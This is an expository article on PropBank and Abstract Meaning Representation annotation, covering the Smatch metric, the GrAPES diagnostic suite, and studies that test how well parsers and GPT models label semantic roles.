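# PropBank, AMR and other annotated linguistic resources as diagnostic benchmarks for language models

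## What PropBank and AMR record about a sentence

PropBank and Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) are schemes for writing down what a sentence means. Both record which event a sentence describes and what part each participant plays in it. Linguists have applied them by hand to large collections of text, mostly English, and the names also refer to those collections.

For most of their history, the collections were used to train and test specialised software. Researchers now also use them to examine large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluently, but fluency doesn't show that a model keeps track of who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words and are equally good English, but they report different events. Where an expert has already recorded who bit whom, a researcher can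 compare that record with a model's analysis of the sentence or its answers to questions about it.

### Who broke what

A predicate is the word, usually a verb, that names the event or state a clause describes. Each participant fills a semantic role, such as the one who acts or the one acted upon. In "She broke the window", the predicate is *broke*, *she* is the breaker and *the window* is the thing broken. Grammatical position does not reliably indicate these roles, as two rewordings show. In the table, ARG0 and ARG1 are PropBank's labels for the breaker and the thing broken.

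| Sentence | Grammatical subject | ARG0 | ARG1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She broke the window. | she | she | the window |
| The window broke. | the window | (not mentioned) | the window |
| The window was broken by her. | the window | by her | the window |

The window is the object in "She broke the window" and the subject in "The window broke", but in both it is the thing that breaks. A passive verb form would signal this change, but both sentences are active. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) uses this pair to show that a purely grammatical analysis identifies subjects and objects but not their roles. A general rule about verbs without objects would not help, because verbs differ. The subject is the player in both "The sergeant played taps" and "The sergeant played".

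PropBank, short for Proposition Bank, began as role labels added to the grammatical trees of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with a tree for every sentence. Palmer and colleagues concluded that no automatic conversion from grammar to roles could be fully accurate, and they had people check and correct the labels.

### Rolesets, numbered arguments and modifiers

It is hard to draw up one list of roles that suits every verb. PropBank's designers avoided the problem by defining roles verb by verb and giving them numbers. One sense of a predicate together with its numbered roles is a roleset, and the rolesets for a word sit in a dictionary entry that PropBank's makers call a frame file. The University of Colorado's *Predicate: break*, the frame file for that verb, gives these roles for break.01, the sense of causing something to be no longer whole:

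- ARG0: breaker
- ARG1: thing broken
- ARG2: instrument
- ARG3: pieces
- ARG4: what ARG1 broke away from

Few sentences fill every slot. In an older version of the file, the University of Colorado's *break v*, "John broke the window with a rock" is the example of an instrument, and "The window broke into a million pieces" is the example of ARG3 without a breaker. Both belong to break.01. A sentence that leaves out some participants does not need a new roleset if the kind of event is the same.

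A different set of participants calls for a new roleset. Breaking a law or an oath is break.18, which has a violator and a thing violated but no role for pieces. The verb *decline* also has separate rolesets for different senses. Decline.01, to go down, has no ARG0, and the subject of "its net income declined" is ARG1. In decline.02, to refuse, the spokesman who "declined to elaborate" is ARG0. Labeling the subject of *declined* therefore requires identifying the sense of the verb first.

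Across PropBank's dictionary, ARG0 is generally the participant most like an agent, and ARG1 the one most like a patient, the thing affected. The frame file defines what the higher numbers mean for each verb sense. ARG2 is the instrument for break.01, the source of the thing accepted for accept.01, and the distance moved for edge.01, as in a share price that edges up 3%. A person or program, including a language model, therefore needs the frame file as well as an understanding of the sentence to label it with PropBank roles.

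PropBank has a shared set of modifier labels, all beginning with ArgM, for information that can accompany any verb, such as when, where, how or why. The 2005 version had eleven, including ArgM-TMP for time, ArgM-LOC for place, ArgM-MNR for manner, ArgM-CAU for cause and ArgM-NEG for negation. One of the newspaper sentences in the paper, "He wouldn't accept anything of value from those he was writing about", has both numbered and modifier labels. *He* is ARG0, *anything of value* is ARG1 and the phrase beginning with *from* is ARG2, while *would* takes ArgM-MOD, the label for modal verbs, and *n't* takes ArgM-NEG.

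PropBank at first covered only verbs. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) describes how its developers later added nouns, adjectives and fixed expressions, then merged related words into shared rolesets. The verb *fear*, the noun *fear* and the adjective *afraid* now all share the roleset fear.01. The developers made this change partly because AMR annotators needed one entry for an event, whatever part of speech expressed it.

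### From labels to a graph

PropBank annotates each predicate separately, so "John tried to kick the football" gets one list of roles for *tried* and another for *kick*. AMR represents the whole sentence as a single graph of concepts connected by labelled relations. According to Mansouri (2025), *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, an early version of the idea dates from 1998 and the current scheme from 2013.

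An annotator given the sentence "The dog did not bite the child" begins by identifying three concepts: a biting event, a dog and a child. Each becomes a node of the graph. The words *the* and *did* get no node. Tense is one of several things AMR omits, so the graph does not show that the sentence is in the past tense.

AMR labels the biting node with a sense taken from PropBank. The University of Colorado's *Predicate: bite* has a single roleset, bite.01, whose ARG0 is the biter and whose ARG1 is the entity bitten. AMR writes the name with a hyphen, as bite-01. This node is the root, or top, of the graph because the sentence as a whole is about biting. Edges are labelled arrows between nodes. An ARG0 edge runs from bite-01 to the dog, and an ARG1 edge runs from bite-01 to the child.

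At this stage the graph fits "The dog bit the child", which is exactly what the sentence denies. To finish, the annotator attaches a relation called polarity to the biting node and gives it a minus sign as its value. In the bracketed notation that AMR uses, the result looks like this:

```
(b / bite-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (c / child))
```

The notation is older than AMR and comes from PENMAN, a project on computer-generated sentences. The terms used here come from the documentation for Penman, a software package that works with such graphs. The letter before each slash is a variable, a short name for the node, and the word after the slash is the node's concept. A colon introduces a relation, and the relation's target follows it. The target is usually another node in its own brackets, but the minus sign is a constant and has no variable.

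The graph encodes six statements: b is a biting event, d is a dog, c is a child, d is the ARG0 of b, c is the ARG1 of b, and b has negative polarity. Smatch, the standard score for AMR graphs, counts how many such statements two graphs share.

"The child was not bitten by the dog" has the same graph. AMR is designed to give sentences with the same meaning the same analysis wherever possible. "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine" also share one graph, although the event is a verb in the first and a noun in the second.

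### One participant, two roles

In the biting example each participant has one role and so one arrow pointing at it. Many sentences are less tidy. In "The dog tried to bite the child" the dog appears once in the words and twice in the meaning, as the one that tries and as the one that would do the biting. Under the rule on the annotators' guide page *Coreference (AMR annotation guidance)*, the annotator writes the dog out once and then reuses its variable:

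```
(t / try-01
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (b / bite-01
            :ARG0 d
            :ARG1 (c / child)))
```

The variable d in the fourth line refers back to the dog in the second, so the dog is a single node with two incoming edges, one from try-01 and one from bite-01. This is called reentrancy. If the annotator had written a new node in the fourth line, such as `(d2 / dog)`, the graph would describe a dog that tried to have another dog bite the child. Reentrancy also makes the structure a graph rather than a tree, since a node in a tree has at most one incoming edge.

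A participant can have more than two roles. The Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that distributes language data, gives this example in its documentation for the AMR collection: "Pascale was charged with public intoxication and resisting arrest". Pascale is the person charged, the person intoxicated, the person resisting and the person under arrest. The name appears only once, and there is no pronoun. Readers infer the other three roles without noticing, but the annotator has to write each one out.

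### How people made the annotations

For the original PropBank, a rule-based program first proposed labels, about 83% of them correct in a pilot, and annotators then corrected them. The annotators worked verb by verb, so one person saw many uses of *decline* in a row. *Adjudicating LLMs as PropBank Annotators* (Bonn, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two decisions behind each annotation. The annotator picks the roleset that fits, then marks the phrases that fill its numbered roles or serve as modifiers. Annotators could consult the definitions and a set of annotated example sentences throughout.

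Two people independently labelled each verb, and a small team of linguists settled their few disagreements. More than 30 annotators worked on the project, from undergraduates to people with doctorates, and Palmer and colleagues report that most were comfortable with the task within three days.

AMR annotators write a whole graph for each sentence, using an editor with the PropBank frame files built in. The guidelines describe the finished graph but do not prescribe an order of steps, and annotators need not record which word each node came from, which makes the work fast. Most graphs had only one annotator, so errors remain that a second might have caught.

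The first PropBank contains over 110,000 annotated predicates in roughly 50,000 sentences, with frame files for some 3,300 verbs. OntoNotes, a later collection that adds broadcasts, telephone calls and web pages, has nearly 350,000 annotated verbs and about 40,000 nouns. AMR grew over three releases from about 13,000 sentences to about 39,000, and then to 59,255 in AMR 3.0 (Knight, Badarau and colleagues, 2020). More than half of those sentences come from online discussion forums. The rest include news reports, weblogs, Wikipedia and 49 sentences from Aesop's fables.

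### What the corpora were for

This work began before large language models existed. Palmer and colleagues wanted to count how often English verbs shift their participants around, as *break* does, and to give computers data for learning roles. They were thinking of applications such as question answering, machine translation and information extraction. Developers trained programs to label roles or turn sentences into AMR graphs using thousands of annotated sentences, then tested them on sentences they had held back.

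AMR 3.0 is divided for this use into 55,635 sentences for training, 1,722 for tuning during development and 1,898 for the final test. Similarly, entrants in SemEval's 2016 *Task 8*, a public contest, received English sentences with their graphs, built a parser and ran it on new sentences. The parser with the highest Smatch score won.

Role labelling had its own contests and still has benchmarks. Pradhan and colleagues trained a labelling program on OntoNotes and tested it on several collections. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The program scored 83.2 on OntoNotes text with up-to-date annotations and 77.3 on the Brown corpus, which includes fiction published before 1961.

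A score of this kind measures how closely a program reproduces the annotators' decisions, including their conventions. Parsers were built to do exactly that. A general-purpose language model may never have been given the rules for numbering arguments such as ARG2, so a low score could reflect unfamiliarity with the scheme as easily as a misunderstanding of the sentence.

### Three neighbouring schemes

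FrameNet, a project of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, defines roles for situations instead of for individual verbs. Its Commerce frame has a BUYER, a SELLER, GOODS and MONEY, and these roles stay the same whether the sentence uses *buy* or *sell*.

Proto-role annotation records properties of each participant in an event instead of giving the participant a role name. It goes back to the linguist David Dowty, who argued in 1991 that being an agent or a patient is a matter of degree. In a 2015 version, a crowd worker answered 18 questions about each participant, such as how likely it was that the participant changed in the event. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* builds on this version.

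Question-answer role annotation, or QA-SRL, replaces role labels with questions in ordinary English. For a sentence about two people shot in a confrontation with police, *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions "Who was shot?" and "Who shot someone?", each with the words of the sentence that answer it. An annotator or a language model can do this without having seen a frame file.

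## How a diagnostic benchmark differs from a single test score

Developers of AMR parsers have usually reported a single Smatch score for a whole test set. That score is enough to rank parsers that differ a lot, but it does not show which parts of a sentence's meaning a parser gets wrong. A graph can score highly even if it reverses who did what to whom. A diagnostic benchmark groups its items by linguistic phenomenon and scores each phenomenon separately.

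### How Smatch compares two graphs

Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, call each statement that a graph encodes a triple. Their score turns the number of triples that a parser's graph shares with the gold annotation into a figure between 0 and 1:

Smatch = 2M / (P + G)

Here M is the number of triples that appear in both graphs, P the number in the parser's graph and G the number in the gold graph. The formula is the F1 measure, which combines precision (M/P, the fraction of the parser's triples that are right) with recall (M/G, the fraction of the gold triples that the parser found).

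The letters that name the nodes are arbitrary, so the number of triples two graphs share depends on how their nodes are paired. Smatch uses the one-to-one pairing that gives the most shared triples.

Suppose a parser reads "The dog bit the child" and produces the graph for "The child bit the dog". Each graph has five triples. The table pairs the nodes by concept, b with x, d with y and c with z.

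| Gold: "The dog bit the child" | Parser: "The child bit the dog" | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
| b is a biting event | x is a biting event | yes |
| d is a dog | y is a dog | yes |
| c is a child | z is a child | yes |
| d is the ARG0 of b | z is the ARG0 of x | no |
| c is the ARG1 of b | y is the ARG1 of x | no |

Three triples match, so the score is (2 × 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.60. Pairing the two biters with each other would make both role triples match but not the dog or child triple, so the count would still be three. No other pairing does better. ISI's *Quick Tutorial of Smatch Calculator* (2012), from the institute where Cai and Knight worked, contains the same calculation for a boy watching television and a girl watching a boy.

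These calculations leave out the top node, which some versions of the tool count as an extra triple. *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* (2019) lists such a triple, and its published scores can be reproduced only by counting it. Both graphs here have the biting event at the top, so including the top triple gives four matches out of six, a score of 0.67.

If the same clause is part of a longer sentence whose graph has 25 triples, a parser that reverses the dog and the child but gets everything else right has only two wrong triples. Its score is (2 × 23) / (25 + 25) = 0.92, and counting the top node leaves it at 0.92 after rounding. Dropping a negation lowers the score even less. If the gold graph has 25 triples and the parser's graph lacks only the minus sign that turns "bit" into "did not bite", the score is 0.98.

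Finding the best pairing is hard because two graphs with 15 nodes each allow more than a trillion one-to-one pairings. The standard tool therefore starts from a reasonable guess and improves it step by step, with several restarts. In a test on 200 pairs of graphs, Cai and Knight found that a good first guess plus four random restarts always reached the best score. Opitz (2023), in *Smatch++*, objects that users of this kind of search cannot know how far a result might be from the best one, and recommends an exact method.

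### Parsers at human level on paper

Researchers also use Smatch to measure how well human annotators agree, so parsers can be compared with people. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) cites figures from AMR's designers in which an average annotator scored 0.83 against the agreed annotation on news text and 0.79 on web text. Newly trained annotators scored 0.71 against one another. By 2022, parsers built by fine-tuning the language models BART and T5 on AMR graphs scored between 0.82 and 0.84.

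Those scores don't establish that parsers had caught up with people. As the biting example shows, equal scores need not mean equal quality. Two annotators may lose triples because they disagree over a debatable verb sense, even though the meaning is intact, while a parser may lose fewer triples but reverse who did what to whom.

Opitz and Frank tested this by running one BART parser and one T5 parser on AMR 3.0 and on *The Little Prince*, which also has gold graphs, and picking sentences on which the two parsers disagreed. An experienced annotator then judged 800 graphs, 400 from each collection, comparing each with its sentence rather than with the gold graph. A graph was acceptable if it was fully valid, deviated only very slightly from the sentence's meaning, or gave an odd but permissible reading.

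The annotator accepted 62% of the graphs from each parser on AMR 3.0, and 58% from the BART parser and 69% from the T5 parser on *The Little Prince*. The parsers probably fail less often on ordinary text, because the sample consisted of sentences on which they disagreed, and such sentences tend to be hard. They averaged 0.77 on the AMR 3.0 sample, below their usual scores. One person made all the judgements. Even so, over a third of the sampled graphs misstated their sentence in a way that mattered.

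A graph's score can differ sharply from a human judgment of whether it captures the meaning. In one passage, the narrator describes being amazed when an odd little voice woke him. A parser left out the waking and made the voice the cause of the amazement. Its graph scored 0.88, but the annotator rejected it. For "Looking over to the flag", the gold graph has look-over-06, a PropBank sense that means examining something idly. Both parsers chose the plainer look-01 and scored 0.2, but the annotator accepted both graphs.

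Low scores can also come from differences in notation. AMR's guidelines let annotators write some relations either as an edge or as a node. A school's location can be a `:location` edge to a street, or a node called be-located-at-91 that connects the two. When Opitz rewrote every such relation in a gold test set as a node, the rewritten graphs scored only 73.9 out of 100 against the originals, although their meaning had not changed. The effect on real parsers' scores is much smaller, because annotators and parsers both mostly use edges. Converting the parser's output and the gold graphs to the same form raised one parser's score from 81.4 to 82.8. Boritchev and Heinecke (2023), in *Error Exploration for Automatic Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, examined the 50 lowest-scoring English graphs from another parser. They attributed seven to this difference in notation and three to mistakes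 in the gold graphs.

A total score for a test set also hides how much each sentence contributes. The usual method pools all the triples, so sentences with more triples count for more. Opitz and Frank compare "The bird sings", which has three triples, with "Jon Bon Jovi sings", which has eight because AMR spells out the parts of a name. Names are easy for parsers, but the name accounts for most of the triples in the second sentence. On the AMR 3.0 sample, the BART parser led by two points with pooled triples but had no lead when every sentence counted equally.

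Smatch is still useful for telling weak parsers from strong ones. Opitz and Frank also ran an older parser, more than 20 points below human agreement, on 50 sentences, and Smatch ranked it correctly against the newer parsers every time. Smatch is less reliable when all the parsers are good and the remaining errors are few, small and unequal in importance.

### Repairing the metric

One response is to keep the single number but change what it counts. *SemBLEU* (Song and Gildea, 2019) adapts BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the word sequences two texts share. SemBLEU instead counts the chains of connected nodes that two graphs share. A chain has one to three nodes and includes the edges between them.

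In the biting example, the three single nodes (bite-01, dog and child) all match, but neither of the two-node chains does. The gold graph has "bite-01 ARG0 dog" and "bite-01 ARG1 child", and the reversed graph has "bite-01 ARG0 child" and "bite-01 ARG1 dog". Smatch gives credit for an ARG0 edge whenever the nodes at its two ends have been paired, even if their concepts differ, while SemBLEU requires the concepts to match too. This requirement also stops unrelated sentences from collecting points. "The girl asked the boy to leave" and "The woman made two pies" score 25 out of 100 on Smatch because both graphs have an ARG0 and an ARG1.

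Song and Gildea tested SemBLEU against human preferences using 200 comparisons between the outputs of two parsers, drawn from 100 sentences. Three annotators voted on which graph was better in each comparison. SemBLEU agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time and Smatch 76.5%, a difference of ten comparisons. With single nodes alone, SemBLEU's agreement fell to 69.5%, so its advantage comes from the longer chains. SemBLEU is also much faster than Smatch because it doesn't search for the best pairing.

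SemBLEU is fast because it replaces each variable with its concept, but this loses information. Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020), in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, give an example with two men. In one graph, a man sees the other man in the other man, and in the second, he sees himself in the other man. SemBLEU replaces both variables with *man*, so it treats the graphs as identical and gives a perfect score. The score can also depend on which graph comes first. Two parses of one sentence scored 0.42 in one order and 0.80 in the other. Swapping the order changed the score for more than 80% of the pairs they tested, by 3.2 points on average, compared with 0.1 for Smatch.

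Opitz and Frank later compared nine automatic metrics and variants with their annotator's judgements. All of them beat chance at picking the better of two graphs. Telling acceptable graphs from unacceptable ones was much harder, and on that task SemBLEU did not differ significantly from chance on either collection. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, still chose SemBLEU for the narrower purpose of evaluating a language model's repairs to parser output, because correcting a role changed the SemBLEU score more than the Smatch score.

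If a parser scores 84, its developer cannot tell from that number whether to work on negation, pronouns or rare words. The University of Edinburgh's scoring script *amr evaluation* was an early response to this problem. It gives eight separate scores, including one each for negation, named entities, PropBank roles and reentrancy (one node filling several roles), on the grounds that a parser may do well on one subtask and worse on another.

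The eight numbers all come from the same test, and some are hard to interpret. One is Smatch recomputed with PropBank senses ignored, so the gap between it and ordinary Smatch should show how many senses a parser gets wrong. For AMRBart, a strong parser, both numbers are 84, which would suggest it makes no errors in choosing senses. But in a test aimed directly at common senses, AMRBart chose the wrong sense about 10% of the time when it had identified the right word.

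### GrAPES, a test built by phenomenon

*AMR Parsing is Far from Solved* (Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GrAPES, the Granular AMR Parsing Evaluation Suite, which evaluates parsers separately on each phenomenon. It has 19,590 data points in 36 categories, grouped into nine sets that cover phenomena such as pronouns, rare words, names, ambiguous words and deeply nested clauses. The team chose some categories that they expected parsers to handle well and others they expected to be nearly impossible.

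The items come from four sources:

- The AMR 3.0 test set supplied 15,441 data points. A script pulled out candidate sentences for a category, such as every sentence with a word that is rare in the training data. If more than a tenth of an initial sample proved wrong, ambiguous or off the topic, the team filtered the category by hand.
- Grammars written for the purpose generated 3,643, each sentence with its graph. A grammar can nest clauses to any depth, including depths that never occur in the training data.
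- Existing collections of difficult sentences supplied 307. The team added AMR annotations to them.
- The team wrote 199 by hand for phenomena too rare to find in the test set.

A diagnostic benchmark also scores a parser's output differently. In "The mechanic ran across the room to the centrifuge and turned it off", a parser might attach *to the centrifuge* to *the room* instead of *ran*. If that is its only mistake, its Smatch score is 92. GrAPES checks only whether the graph has the right edge from run-02 to centrifuge, so the parser scores zero on that item. For a rare word, GrAPES checks whether the right node appears anywhere in the graph. For nested sentences, it requires the structure of the whole graph to match, because one misplaced edge can mean that the parser has missed the pattern.

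A narrow check can still attribute an error to the wrong cause. Suppose the parser attaches everything correctly but writes *machine* where the gold graph has *centrifuge*. Because the parser's graph has no centrifuge node, the check finds no edge to one and records an attachment error. GrAPES handles this with a prerequisite score, which measures how often the nodes that the check depends on are present. A parser's attachment score cannot exceed its prerequisite score.

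For whole-graph categories, the team instead uses sanity checks, which are simpler sentences with the same vocabulary but without the difficulty under test. For example, a parser that fails on a sentence with five stacked adjectives is also tested on sentences with only one. If it handles those, the stacking caused the failure, not the vocabulary.

### What the profile showed

Groschwitz and colleagues tested three parsers of different designs. The AM Parser assembles a graph from smaller pieces by explicit rules. A 2020 parser by Cai and Lam builds the graph step by step, going back and forth between the sentence and the unfinished graph. AMRBart, from 2022, is a version of BART fine-tuned to write graphs. The table shows each parser's overall Smatch score and its scores in five categories, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The range for AMRBart is a 95% confidence interval, which indicates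 how much the score might change with a different sample of the same size.

| Category | AM Parser | Cai and Lam | AMRBart | AMRBart's range | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smatch on the AMR 3.0 test set | 75 | 75 | 84 | not given | 1,898 sentences |
| Several adjectives before one noun | 72 | 32 | 98 | 87–100 | 40 |
| Frequent predicate senses | 81 | 81 | 86 | 84–88 | 1,654 |
| Subjects that undergo the event ("I fell") | 50 | 69 | 71 | 57–82 | 48 |
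| Attachment of prepositional phrases | 53 | 43 | 66 | 61–71 | 325 |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 2 | 5 | 32 | 20–48 | 40 |

The AM Parser and the Cai and Lam parser both score 75 on Smatch, but the AM Parser is far ahead on stacked adjectives and the Cai and Lam parser leads on "I fell". All three parsers passed the sanity check for adjectives, which uses one adjective per noun, so the score of 32 reflects trouble with stacking.

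The "I fell" category tests semantic roles. Like the window in "The window broke", the subject of *fell* is ARG1, the participant that undergoes the event. AMRBart's score of 71 here is only a little better than its 66 on prepositional phrases, but its prerequisite scores differ more. It had the necessary nodes in place 95% of the time on prepositional phrases and only 79% of the time on verbs like *fall*. When the nodes were present, it drew the right edge in about 69% of the prepositional phrase items and about 90% of the "I fell" items. Its main difficulty with *fall* was finding the right nodes, while its main difficulty with prepositional phrases was connecting them.

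The last row uses sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", *they* refers to the councilmen. If *feared* is replaced with *advocated*, *they* refers to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine who *they* are, so a reader has to consider who would fear or advocate violence. AMRBart drew the right edge in 32% of items. The nodes needed for that edge were present in 65% of items (the prerequisite score), so AMRBart got the edge wrong about half the time even when it had the nodes.

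Groschwitz and colleagues note that larger models fine-tuned for the Winograd challenge itself had passed 95%, so AMRBart's result does not prove that language models of the time were unable to work out the pronoun. AMRBart may have done worse because it is smaller or because it had to express its answer as a graph, and the test cannot separate those two explanations.

Another category, unseen predicate senses, has a clear cause of failure. PropBank's sense numbers are arbitrary, so a parser can't work out the number in fill-in-07 from the meaning of filling in for a colleague. A parser that hasn't seen the sense in training has to look it up, and none of the three could. They scored 5, 0 and 0, though AMRBart still found the right verb 85% of the time. A low score here reflects a lack of access to the dictionary and is little evidence of whether a parser has understood the sentence.

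Sorting items by structure also rules out the explanation that parsers simply fail on long sentences. AMRBart got 63% of graphs exactly right when clauses were nested inside one another, as in "You knew that I said that the men left", but 17% when the nesting was inside a relative clause, although the sentences in these categories were of similar length.

The narrow categories also revealed a bias. Groschwitz and colleagues manually checked 30 of AMRBart's graphs for sentences like "The kids who I said liked the astronaut actually hated her after all". The parser linked the pronoun to the right person in 14 of 15 sentences with *him* but 7 of 15 with *her*. The nouns in the test, such as *astronaut*, *doctor* and *soldier*, all happened to be stereotypically male.

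A single score on harder sentences would not have revealed this profile. When Yuen and colleagues scored AMRBart on all of GrAPES with plain Smatch, it got 0.80, compared with 0.84 on the ordinary AMR 3.0 test set. The four-point drop shows that the GrAPES sentences are harder, but the average hides AMRBart's 98 on adjectives and 32 on pronouns.

### What makes a test diagnostic, and what it costs

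The same design can work for tests that don't involve graphs, including those that ask a language model questions in ordinary English. Each item has to test one phenomenon, and the score has to depend on that phenomenon alone. If a model gets "Who was bitten?" wrong after reading "The dog bit the child", the error suggests a problem with semantic roles, provided that the model knows the words and understands the question. Control items check whether it does, like the sanity checks in GrAPES. Another way to isolate a phenomenon is to change one feature of a sentence and see whether the answer changes, which is the idea behind minimal pairs.

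The answer key must also be unambiguous. When a sentence has two valid readings and the key records only one, a system that gives the other is marked wrong. A few such errors barely change the average on an ordinary test set, but in a category of 40 items, four would lower a perfect system's score by ten points. This is why so much effort went into filtering the items in GrAPES.

The main drawback of a diagnostic benchmark is that some of its categories are small. In one suite of 19,590 data points, a few categories hold most of the items. Frequent predicate senses have 1,654 items, and AMRBart's confidence interval there is four points wide. The Winograd category has only 40, and the interval runs from 20 to 48. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many items, and for some phenomena the corpus doesn't contain that many. The entire AMR 3.0 test set yielded only 36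 usable items for pronouns and other references that need world knowledge.

Wide confidence intervals limit what one can conclude from comparing two systems. On sentences that nest verbs such as *want* and *force*, the AM Parser scored 48 and AMRBart 36, although AMRBart scores higher on Smatch. With 50 items, the intervals are 35 to 61 and 24 to 50, which overlap so much that the reversal could be chance. Larger differences are more reliable, such as AMRBart's 98 against the Cai and Lam parser's 32 on adjectives, where the intervals are far apart.

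Tuning a parser on the items in a diagnostic suite can raise its score on them without improving it on other sentences. GrAPES has no separate development set, and most of its items come from the standard test set, so Groschwitz and colleagues advise developers to tune only on the items that come from elsewhere and to report any use of the suite during development.

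## Asking models to label semantic roles

The most direct way to test a language model with PropBank is to have it do the annotator's job. The researcher gives the model a sentence and a verb, asks for the verb's roleset and arguments, and compares the answer with the gold annotation. The task is metalinguistic, meaning that the model must describe the sentence rather than reply to it. Scores depend heavily on how much of the annotation scheme the researcher explains and how much of the work is left to the model.

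### Thirty-five new sentences

Bonn and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They picked seven verbs, including *break*, *pour*, *smell* and *rain*, and found five uses of each, mostly in a large corpus of American English. The models might have seen PropBank's published annotations during training, so the team chose sentences from outside PropBank and labelled them itself.

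The verbs appear in three constructions. A transitive sentence has an object, as in "I saw that dude dealing drugs". An intransitive sentence has none, as in "the chair broke under you". A middle sentence also lacks an object. Its subject undergoes the action, and the sentence describes how the action goes, as in "the fine floss breaks easily". Middles are uncommon outside advertising, and the team found some of them in product reviews. The final set has 14 transitive, 13 intransitive and 8 middle sentences.

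Each model received three prompts. The zero-shot prompt named the verb and asked for a PropBank annotation without examples. The few-shot prompt added three annotated sentences with the verb *hike*, one for each construction. The third prompt included those examples and also gave the correct roleset, which human annotators have to choose themselves.

The team scored the answers in three ways:

- An exact match has the right phrases, the right numbers and the right modifier labels.
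- A core-argument match is the same, except that one modifier label may stand in for another, such as ArgM-LOC for ArgM-TMP.
- A numbered-argument match ignores modifiers. It requires the right number on the right participant, even if the model marks a few words too many or too few.

| Model and prompt | Exact | Core-argument | Numbered-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 8.6% | 8.6% | 17.1% |
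| GPT-3.5, three examples | 11.4% | 17.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5, examples and roleset | 2.9% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 8.6% | 17.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 14.3% | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4, examples and roleset | 22.9% | 22.9% | 48.6% |

At best, GPT-4 labelled 17 of the 35 sentences correctly (48.6%). The roleset helped it most where the argument numbers are hard to guess. In "Our guy smells incredible", the guy is ARG1 because the roleset for giving off an odour has no ARG0. GPT-4 labelled this sentence correctly only when it had the roleset.

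The same information made GPT-3.5 worse. With both of the simpler prompts, it had correctly labelled a sentence about activists who "broke some doors and windows of the halls". When the prompt listed the roles of break.01, the model added an ARG4, the thing that something breaks away from, and filled it with "away from the halls", a phrase that does not occur in the sentence.

### Word order or meaning

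The overall score is less informative than its breakdown by construction. These are GPT-4's numbered-argument matches with the most generous prompt:

| Construction | Sentences | Correct | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 14 | 12 | 85.7% |
| Intransitive | 13 | 3 | 23.1% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 25.0% |

In an active transitive sentence, PropBank's numbers usually follow the grammar, with the subject as ARG0 and the object as ARG1. A labeller could do well on such sentences by applying that rule without considering what the verb means. The rule fails on "the chair broke under you", where the subject is the thing broken, and on the floss example. It happens to work for "This fellow writes abominably", where the subject is the writer. Only the sentences without objects can distinguish a model that tracks roles from one that labels by position, and GPT-4 labelled 5 of those 21 correctly.

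That makes the contrast a diagnostic result in the sense of the previous section. The verbs and the prompt are the same across constructions, so unfamiliar vocabulary or a confusing instruction would not explain why the score falls from 86% to about 24%. The set is tiny, and one more correct answer would raise the middle score by 12.5 points. But if construction made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

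Bonn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 cannot identify the same roles across different constructions, but some of their examples complicate that conclusion. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly labelled the floss ARG1. After it saw the three *hike* sentences, two of which have an ARG0 subject, it changed the floss to ARG0. It also changed the adverb to ARG1 in the sentence about the fellow who writes abominably. The examples in the prompt seem to have made it use numbered labels too freely.

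Other errors did not involve subjects. In a sentence about people who cover their washing on rainy days, GPT-4 labelled the washing as ARG2 of *rain*, the thing rained upon. This is a reasonable guess about the situation, but the washing belongs to a different clause, and PropBank does not allow it as an argument of *rain*.

In a follow-up, the team used examples with the same verb and construction as the test sentence, and both models improved. They could copy a pattern they had just seen but had more trouble applying it from *hike* to *break*.

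### Which human figure to compare

Bonn and colleagues compare GPT-4's score of 48.6% with a human figure of 88.3%, the rate of agreement between trained annotators on other PropBank text. The two numbers measure different things, and the gap is much wider when the measures match. The human figure is for core-argument matches, on which GPT-4's best score is 22.9%. On exact matches, the annotators reached 84.8% and GPT-4 again reached 22.9%.

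Part of the difficulty is that the models were given only the words, while PropBank annotators attach labels to a finished grammatical tree, which largely settles where each phrase begins and ends. GPT-4 marked the right phrases, regardless of label, in 43% to 51% of the sentences, depending on the prompt. In one sentence the gold annotation marks *when* as the time expression, while GPT-4 marked "On days when". Such an answer fails the core-argument test even if every role is right.

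### Splitting the job into steps

*On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025) separates finding phrases from naming their roles. This much larger study tested the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 44,609 pairs from OntoNotes, each made up of a predicate and one of its numbered arguments.

In the full pipeline, GPT-4o marked the predicates in the sentence, chose a roleset from a list, marked each predicate's arguments and picked a role for each argument from the roleset's descriptions. It did this over a series of prompts, each of which included its earlier answers. In the other versions, the researchers supplied the predicate, roleset and argument phrases from the gold annotation, and the model picked only the role.

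| What GPT-4o had to do | Correct roles |
|---|---|
| Every step | 23.2% |
| Choose the role only, one argument per prompt | 87.9% |
| Choose the role only, all arguments of a predicate together | 93.6% |
| Choose the role only, after a record of correct earlier steps | 94.2% |

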